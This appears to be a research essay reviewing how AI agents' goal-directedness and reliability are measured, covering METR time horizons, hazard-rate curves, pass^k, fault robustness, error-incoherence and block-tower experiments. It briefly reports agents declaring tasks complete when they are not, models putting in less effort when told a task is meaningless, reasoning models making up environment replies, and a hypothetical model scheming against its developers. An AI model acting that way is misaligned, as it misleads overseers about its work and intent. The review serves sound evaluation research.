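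Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the measurements were.

He inferred from the rough fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks in a row, any of which can cause the attempt to fail. He also inferred that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

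The shape of the curve is not evidence that agents in 2025 recovered poorly from errors, though they may well have. The careful and the clumsy agent both have a constant hazard of 1% per step, yet the clumsy one repairs nine errors out of ten. A constant hazard is compatible with any repair rate, as long as the combination of errors and repairs stays the same throughout the task.

Ord noticed that people did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks that had gone wrong. Another explanation he gave is that the data pool people of different ability, and the hazard for such a pool falls even if each person's hazard is constant.

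### A hazard rate that falls

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is the next simplest curve in survival analysis. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, it can be written as

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

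The shape parameter κ (kappa) controls how the hazard changes during a task. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's original model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
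| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model. For leading models it was about 0.6 to 0.9, and Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. Kwa and colleagues also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a κ between about 0.6 and 0.8.

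So if people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Larger models did not have a lower κ, and κ hardly changed as models improved. The improvement came from a change in the curve's other parameter, λ (lambda), which lowered the hazard by the same factor at every point of the task.

κ could be read as a measure of error correction, because an agent that is good at repair should become less likely to fail as it goes, having understood the job and being able to deal with whatever comes up. If so, people correct errors better than agents do, and agents' time horizons grew over several years while their recovery stayed much the same. The strong reading would then be false for time horizons. Hamilton leaned towards the conclusion that people correct errors better, but warned that the estimates rest on limited data.

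### Falling hazards without any repair

The basic problem with this reading is that METR records only whether each attempt succeeded, not when the agent went wrong. These models estimate the hazard by comparing success on one-hour and two-hour tasks, as though each two-hour task were a one-hour task with another hour added. If the two sets of tasks differ in some other way, the curve changes shape even though nothing has changed within a run.

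Suppose an agent never corrects its errors and has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones. Half the tasks of every length are easy. On tasks of an hour and a half, the agent succeeds at 88% of the easy ones and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 50% overall, so this length is its 50% time horizon. On six-hour tasks, it succeeds at 59% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or about 30% overall. That is nearly the success rate that a κ of 0.37 predicts at four times the horizon. An observer who took a low κ as evidence of error correction would therefore wrongly conclude that this agent recovers from errors much as humans do.

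The hazard falls here because the agent fails the hard tasks early, so nearly all the tasks it still completes at six hours are easy.

METR reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, an agent given six attempts per task would fail all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Many of the consistent failures must therefore come from something the agent could not do, rather than from an error it failed to correct. The consistent successes are harder to interpret, because an agent could succeed every time either by making no errors or by correcting them all.

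David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the time-horizon paper, also said on the AXRP podcast that different tasks may have different failure rates, and that pooling them may be why a logistic curve fitted METR's data better than a constant hazard did. Kwa and colleagues found another sign of these differences. After they adjusted for task length, the successes and failures of different models were still correlated, at 0.38 on average, so some tasks tend to be easier or harder across models than their length predicts.

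Researchers disagree about how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates each task's difficulty from the pattern of which models solve it. In that analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but less than one minute on tasks drawn at random. A METR statistician replied that the analysis probably exaggerates the differences in difficulty, because it doesn't separate them from errors in the recorded task lengths. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings at that point.

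Those errors also affect κ. METR calculated in March 2026 that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If some tasks labelled as four hours really take one hour, agents will do better than expected on "four-hour" tasks, which flattens the curve and lowers κ.

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives the right curve from a model with no steps, errors or repairs. It starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard part, and treats the hardest part as decisive. In the model, a task has a number of randomly drawn difficulties proportional to its length, and an agent has a number of randomly drawn skill levels proportional to its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest skill level exceeds the task's highest difficulty. If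 there are n_T difficulties and n_M skill levels, each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent succeeds with probability n_M / (n_M + n_T).

This is exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. At four times the 50% horizon, it predicts a success rate of 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, the same as a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. The model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hilton does not think the model is literally true, since agents also fail on easier parts. But if a model without recovery reproduces the curve this well, the curve is very weak evidence of recovery.

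The low κ for people may come from extra failures near the start of tasks, which make the hazard look as if it falls steeply afterwards. METR paid people for successes, and Kwa and colleagues say this encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Others lacked the right expertise or seem to have got bored. Kwa and colleagues consider the human horizon of about an hour and a half artificially low for these reasons.

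We cannot even tell from the data which curve is right. METR fitted Weibull and logistic curves to part of its data, and the two predicted results on the left-out task families about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. So most of the apparent differences in slope between models are probably noise, and ranking agents by κ would be a mistake. Ord met the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5. He expected a human-like κ because the model had a long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% horizon, but the estimate was close to those for other models.

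The choice of curve matters most when high reliability is required. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 puts it at about three seconds. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. Even 50% horizons are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

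### Mistakes counted inside runs

Transcripts are better evidence because they show whether the agent went wrong and what it did next. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs by many models on software engineering, computer-use and science tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They judged each step by what the agent knew at that point, and counted it as a mistake only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task.

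After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A wrong step also made the next step about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Real agents therefore sometimes recover, unlike the careful agent in the example, so some of what a horizon measures is recovery, although most runs with a mistake still failed. The 30.5% cannot be used as r in the formula because it describes whole runs, and a run may contain many errors after the first.

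Rahman and colleagues also found that recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Software-engineering agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests revealed what they had missed. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. The same model could therefore look persistent in one setting and helpless in another. Good test suites give agents feedback they can use to correct their errors, and software benchmarks have unusually good test suites.

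In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original error. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample included only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover. They do suggest that a lack of information rarely caused the failures.

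The same study provides rare data on when runs go wrong. The median fault entered 18% of the way through, which could mean that the hazard falls during a run. But a constant hazard would give the same median if the tasks were so hard that about 98% of attempts failed. Wang and colleagues also looked for the earliest fault in each run, which makes the median earlier.

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), success averaged over all ten models fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard predicts about 34%, or somewhat more if calculated model by model. One model, Qwen3 30B, fell faster than predicted, from 75.8% to 22.2%, where a constant hazard predicts 33%. The paper's explanation for the faster fall is that agents persist in their errors instead of recovering. This is doubtful,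 because if errors bunch together in the same runs, more of the other runs have none, and success should fall more slowly with length. A faster fall requires a hazard that rises during the task.

### Horizons in other domains

A time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the agent. When METR applied its method to other benchmarks in 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly an hour or more on software, mathematics and science questions. On benchmarks where an agent operates websites and desktop programs visually, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, although they were growing about as fast. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

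On the strong reading, a model would become up to 100 times less goal-directed when it had to use a mouse. Someone who holds the behavioural definition could accept this, since that definition always specifies a range of disturbances. But a short horizon does not show how much of the difference comes from a higher e and how much from a lower r. Inaccurate clicks caused 75% of failures on one of these benchmarks, according to its creators. A missed click is an error, which raises e, but it is also an ordinary setback from which an agent could recover by looking at the screen and clicking again. If the task fails because of it, r was low as well.

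Success drops similarly on messier tasks within software. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features that make real work awkward, such as an environment that changes by itself or mistakes that are irreversible. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Several of the features are perturbations, so time horizons come mainly from tasks with few perturbations.

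In some domains, a task's length has almost nothing to do with how many obstacles it contains. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would not fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR leaves video out of its main comparison because it suspects that answering a question about a long video takes no more steps than answering one about a short video. If so, a model could have a time horizon of over 16 hours without ever encountering anything to recover from.

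## Repeated trials and injected faults: do the reliability metrics agree?

You can't tell from a time horizon whether an agent avoided mistakes or repaired them. Some testers instead run the same task many times, or break something on purpose and see whether the agent still finishes. Both methods come closer to measuring convergence under perturbation, because the tester knows what changed between attempts. If the resulting metrics all measure goal-directedness, they should rank agents similarly.

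### Where pass^k comes from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the metric pass^k. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a shop's or airline's written policy. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages included the information the customer needed.

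An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts (0.9^8), a measure called pass^8. The older metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits programming problems where tests can identify a working answer. An agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

Testers can't observe an agent's true success rate, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by counting. If an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at a task, there are 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, the true value is 43%. That agent will also get all ten attempts right about a third of the time and score 100%, and over many such tasks its estimates will average about 43%.

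GPT-4o, the best of the models in the original test, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others. It always solved at most a quarter of the tasks, so more than half of its successes came on tasks that it sometimes failed.

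The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeated attempts at these tasks do contain a perturbation. But an agent often can't repair a mistake. For example, the rules let it exchange items from a delivered order only once. In one failed run, the customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged one first and then couldn't exchange the other. On tasks like this, pass^k mostly measures how well an agent avoids mistakes.

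*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate repeatability from quality, but this doesn't fully separate them. If an agent has the same success rate p on every task, the ratio is p³/p = p², which is 0.81 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.25 for one that succeeds half the time.

### Fifteen models under changed conditions

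Rabanser and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that most people can answer but that require web searches, files and calculations, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the remaining 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

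Each model attempted each task five times. Rabanser and colleagues then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o reworded the instructions in five casual versions, with typos and abbreviations.
- Tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00".
- Each tool call had a probability of 0.2 of running into a fault, such as a timeout.

| Metric | Result |
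|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low for all models |
| Similar mix of actions on each run | Fairly high |
| Similar order of actions on each run | Clearly lower |
| Fault robustness | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | Very different from model to model |

They also measured safety and predictability. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence identified the tasks they had failed no better than chance. These qualities matter to customers but are separate from convergence, since a thermostat, for example, converges on a temperature without estimating its chance of success.

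The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so it would not measure goal-directedness well even if one of the three did.

### An agent that always fails scores 1

To compute outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of attempts at a task that succeeded, and average the following over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

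For each task this score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that can only be success or failure. The variance is largest when p is one half, which gives a score of zero.

| Agent | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 100% | 1 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | 0.64 |
| Succeeds 50% of the time on every task | 0.4% | 0 |
| Succeeds 10% of the time on every task | almost 0% | 0.64 |
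| Always fails | 0% | 1 |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 1 |

With only five attempts per task, the possible scores are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so agents look slightly more consistent than they are. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each task will average 0.2 instead of zero.

An agent that always fails has not converged on the tester's chosen outcome, and may not have converged on any other. The consistency formula uses only success and failure, so an agent that ruins the database in five different ways gets the same perfect score of 1 as one that leaves it untouched five times. A task with a wrong answer key also scores 1, because every attempt fails. This may be why removing the faulty airline tasks raised accuracy in every case but did not reliably raise consistency.

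Low outcome consistency is evidence that an agent does not converge on the tested outcome, even though high consistency is not evidence that it does. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time. Repeated runs then begin to differ only because of small differences, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic or a customer's choice of words. In a system that converges, these differences disappear, as a small change to the guess does in Flint's square-root program. If only three of five attempts succeed, small differences have grown into different outcomes.

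### The same end by different paths

Rabanser and colleagues also score how similar an agent's actions are from run to run. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of the actions. For the second score, they count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divide by the length of the longer list, and subtract the result from 1.

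Suppose an agent fixes the login bug on one run by reading a file, editing it and running the tests. On the next run its first edit is wrong, so it reads, edits, tests, edits again and tests again. Both runs end with a working site. Turning the shorter list of actions into the longer one takes two insertions, so the score for order is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The score for the mix of actions is about 0.98. The agent loses points on both scores because it corrected its mistake, while a fixed script that performs the same three actions every time scores 1 on both.

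Under the behavioural definition, an agent's path doesn't matter, and reaching the same outcome by different routes even counts as plasticity. Resource consistency, which measures how steady an agent's resource use is from run to run, has the same problem, because an agent that works harder when something goes wrong uses resources less predictably. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions, and most models' resource use became less predictable.

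Rabanser and colleagues found that agents take a similar mix of actions in a varying order, and they think this shows that agents plan poorly. They may be right, but repairs would leave the same pattern, as in the login example. Comparing only the successful runs of each task would help separate the two explanations. If paths differ a lot between runs that all succeed, the agent has several ways of reaching the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they suggest leaving out the path scores where this flexibility is useful.

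### How hard the injected faults were

Fault robustness is the metric closest to convergence under perturbation:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, capped at 1

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when faults are injected scores 0.9, and so does one whose rate falls from 10% to 9%. The score is capped at 1 for agents that happen to do better with faults than without. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and somewhat lower, but still high, on GAIA.

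The test was easier than one would expect from a fault rate of 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues describe the agent as retrying a failed call up to three times, but in their published pseudocode the fault-injecting software does the retrying. Its three retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the fault reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. Faults that the testing software clears up are not evidence about the agent, however broadly we define the agent.

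Suppose an agent never recovers, and any fault that reaches it ruins the task. It would still keep 90% of its normal success rate on tasks with five tool calls (0.979^5), 65% on tasks with 20 calls, and 53% on tasks with 30. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence of recovery on short tasks and much stronger evidence on long ones.

GAIA's easiest questions take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more, so agents should meet more faults on the hardest questions. If agents could not recover from these faults, their fault robustness should fall as the questions get harder, but for most models it stayed about the same. This suggests that agents recover, although with so few faults a moderate weakness could go unnoticed.

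Recovering from these faults may be easy, though. About 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, which are obvious failures. An agent can deal with most of them by following one rule, which is to retry the call. Only 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which an agent might mistake for real data. Agents seem to do much worse when the problem isn't obvious. In the human-annotated runs described earlier, they solved the task only 30.5% of the time after making their first mistake. That figure and the fault robustness figure come from different tasks and models, and only fault robustness is measured relative to normal accuracy, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

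A direct measure of recovery would use only the runs in which a fault reached the agent. If a share q of runs contain such a fault, and the agent keeps a share s of its normal success rate on those runs, then fault robustness is 1 − q(1 − s). A score of 0.95 means the agent kept 86% of its normal success rate if faults reached 35% of runs, but only 50% if they reached 10% of runs. Readers could tell these cases apart if testers published q along with the score. The hardware-fault experiments mentioned at the start avoid this problem by counting recoveries fault by fault.

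### Could one trait explain the results?

High fault robustness and low outcome consistency could both reflect a single underlying trait, just as an easy and a hard test of the same ability produce high and low scores. When nearly every model gets the maximum score on one test, that test can't rank them, so its results can't be used to check whether another test ranks them the same way.

Differences between models are better evidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness, safety and calibration generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If consistency and robustness both measured goal-directedness, size should not affect them in opposite ways. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

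There are two less interesting explanations. The first is that outcome consistency counts repeated failure as consistent behavior. A small model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task scores 0.64, while a larger one that succeeds on 60% scores only 0.04. Some models on GAIA did become more consistent as the questions got harder, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to consistent failure. The second explanation is temperature. Users can't set it for reasoning models, which include several of the most capable ones, so these models ran at their default settings and may have varied more for that reason. Comparing pass^k, or comparing consistency only on tasks that both models can solve, would remove the first problem but not the second.

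Rewording an instruction differs from injecting a timeout because the instruction gives the agent its target. An agent that fails after a rewording may have pursued the wrong target very effectively. A fixed script that ignores its instructions would score perfectly on the rewording test, so rewording does not count as a perturbation in the sense used here. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but not with casual phrasing. This is less surprising if the fault test measures how well an agent keeps to a target and the rewording test measures how well it works out what the target is.

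Some rewordings may also have changed the difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a casual version already mentions France and Paris.

Two agents can both succeed half the time while one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The last and third rows of the table above show such a pair, with outcome consistencies of 1 and 0 respectively. According to Rabanser and colleagues, high capability would make all these measurements redundant only if the agent never failed. Today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

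This is a good reply, but it also counts against the strong reading. If the metrics carry separate information, they can't all measure one property. If they came to agree as agents improved, that would add little support for the strong reading, because metrics agree near perfect success simply because there are so few failures left to measure. For example, an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts at every task has an outcome consistency of 0.96 and a pass^8 of 92%, whether it avoids mistakes or repairs them.

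*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also separates reliability from goal-directedness. It sorts existing metrics into five dimensions of being an agent, and places consistency and robustness under interaction with the environment. Goal-directed behaviour, described as forming, understanding and achieving objectives, is a separate dimension. The paper's classification doesn't measure how the two are related, but it shows that a link between them is not a standard assumption.

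### Whether failures follow a pattern

Outcome consistency treats all failures alike, so it cannot distinguish an agent that keeps reaching the same wrong outcome from one that fails differently each time. The distinction matters for safety because an agent of the first kind may be pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure it. They gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

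error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance is how much its attempts scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. If an agent's code passes a particular test on a share p of runs, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the success rate.

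An agent that passes a test on 27 of 30 runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that passes on 3 of 30 has 10%. Both would have an outcome consistency of 0.64, because the variance is 0.09 in both cases. Rabanser and colleagues divide that variance by its largest possible value, while Hägele and colleagues divide it by the error. As an agent approaches perfect success, its outcome consistency and error-incoherence both rise, so using both to measure goal-directedness would lead to opposite conclusions.

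Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across many tests by the total error, so the result depends on how failures are spread across the tests. An agent that always passes nine tests in ten and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of zero, while one that passes each test 60% of the time has an error-incoherence of 60%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI risk. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. On software tasks, this share rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started with the lowest share, and less steeply for o4-mini, which started higher.

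This result isn't obvious from the fact that harder tasks cause more mistakes, although one reader objected that it was, because mistakes can be systematic as well as random. If everyone who skips a step in a calculation arrives at the same wrong answer, the error is bias rather than variance. There is also some reason to expect the opposite result, because success rates fall on long tasks and a uniform fall in success would lower error-incoherence.

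Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs of the same task, to rule out differences in difficulty. Runs with more actions than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence, though average scores were similar. But an agent that makes a mistake often needs more actions to recover, so the mistake may cause both the long run and the inconsistent results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that acting for longer makes an agent less coherent. For multiple-choice questions, one critic suggested that a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer one can support more, whichever model is answering.

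Hägele and colleagues note that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. One such correction is to average the answers from several attempts. On science questions, this reduced o4-mini's variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left its bias unchanged. An agent in the world usually can't average over attempts, because it can't undo its actions and start again. It has to correct its errors as it goes, which is what convergence under perturbation requires. The rise with length therefore suggests that agents' corrections do not fully offset their own random errors.

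The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), their errors on easy questions became more systematic. Their errors on the hardest questions became slightly more scattered, but that trend was very noisy.

The clearest increase in error-incoherence came from a toy experiment that closely resembles Flint's square-root program. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They then ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended nearer the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so scatter made up a larger share of the remaining error. In this experiment, the models with the highest error-incoherence were also the best at reaching the target.

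In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) made the related objection that a share of error does not measure the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent although it almost never goes wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also objected that the small models in the toy experiment were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue a wrong goal. This objection again depends on the difference between capability and propensity. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, which the measure would count as noise.

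Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure describes only an agent's errors, not how consistent its successful runs are. He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, but defended the paper. He would still prefer a powerful model whose errors are mostly variance, since a model that schemed against its developers would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. He called the effect of task length extremely robust and the effect of size complex, with a clear increase in two settings out of three. Neither of those two settings gives strong evidence about large language models. One is the toy experiment, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence.

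Another member of the team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The team had not studied whether the errors within a single run are related. This matters more for recovery, because an agent's errors are related when it keeps building on its first mistake but not when it repairs each one. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

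A strongly goal-directed system can still have scattered failures. Flint's program may settle on the negative root or crash when a change to its guess is too large. These failures differ, but the program still converges on the right answer from any guess inside its basin of attraction. Similarly, an agent could recover from almost everything and have a few failures that end in many different ways.

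## Controlled experiments that separate goal-directedness from capability

To measure goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested a model's skills one at a time, calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, and compared that with its actual score:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score predicted from capabilities − random score)

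Suppose random actions score 12 on some task. One agent scores 16 but would be expected to score 18 given its capabilities, so its goal-directedness is (16 − 12) / (18 − 12) = 0.67. Another scores 17 but would be expected to score 20, so its goal-directedness is (17 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 0.63. The second agent performs better but is less goal-directed, because it leaves a larger share of its ability unused. A result below zero means that an agent did worse than chance, and a result above one means that the testers underestimated its capabilities.

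### Building towers from blocks

The tasks take place in a simple text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The agent gives one command at a time, such as picking up or measuring a block. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the agent has this information and can repeat measurements without limit. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, an agent that measures each once will get their order wrong about a third of the time. With five measurements of each, the error rate falls to about 17%, and with 25 it falls to about 2%.

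| Task | What the agent has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose the two towers and also build them | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
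| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All five |

Everitt and colleagues ran a simulation to predict a model's score on the first task. They took the true block heights from a real run and added to each an error the model had made when asked only to estimate a height. The simulated agent then picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights, and the researchers recorded their true heights. They repeated this 10,000 times. For the random score, they picked two blocks at random.

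Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, while the best two of three average 16.25 cm and the best two of five average 17.5 cm. With three blocks, random and perfect play therefore differ by only 1.25 cm on average, so it takes many runs to place a model precisely on the scale between them.

In the two tasks that involve planning and building, the environment has a 20% chance of replacing the agent's action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply. In one published run, the model correctly planned to leave block a on its own and stack the other two. The environment made it pick up b instead of a, and the model put b down and picked up a. It then stacked a on c, contrary to its plan. When a passage about language models appeared, the model praised the explanation and declared its task complete. It would get credit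 for recovering from the random action, but the shorter of its two towers was 5.1 cm tall when 8.9 cm was possible.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since replaced by much stronger ones: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept making up the environment's replies. Each of the eight models attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers discarded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps.

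### How models left ability unused

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they may have fallen slightly short on the two tasks that involve measuring.

The models underused their ability mostly when measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build something than when estimating a height was the whole task. Most models then failed to choose the best blocks, so measuring less was not a sensible shortcut. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

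A more mundane possible explanation is that models get worse as their context gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the context was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. The researchers did not run this test on the GPT or Claude models.

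The goal-directedness score also did not simply track performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a prescribed arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower. They resemble the second agent in the example above.

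Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on information gathering, and telling it that nothing really matters made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its capabilities predicted. That shortfall is hard to reconcile with the finding that it was almost fully goal-directed on the same task. The discrepancy suggests that the exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

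The discouraging prompt is nevertheless some of the best evidence that performance depends on more than capability, since a sentence of discouragement does not remove a skill from a model. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with a wider range of tasks and prompts. Telling models that a task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced their effort and the quality of their work, as judged by another model, while encouragement, such as a promised $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. The five models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the study does not extend the finding to a newer generation. Both results could also reflect compliance, since a model told that its answer doesn't matter may infer that the user wants less effort.

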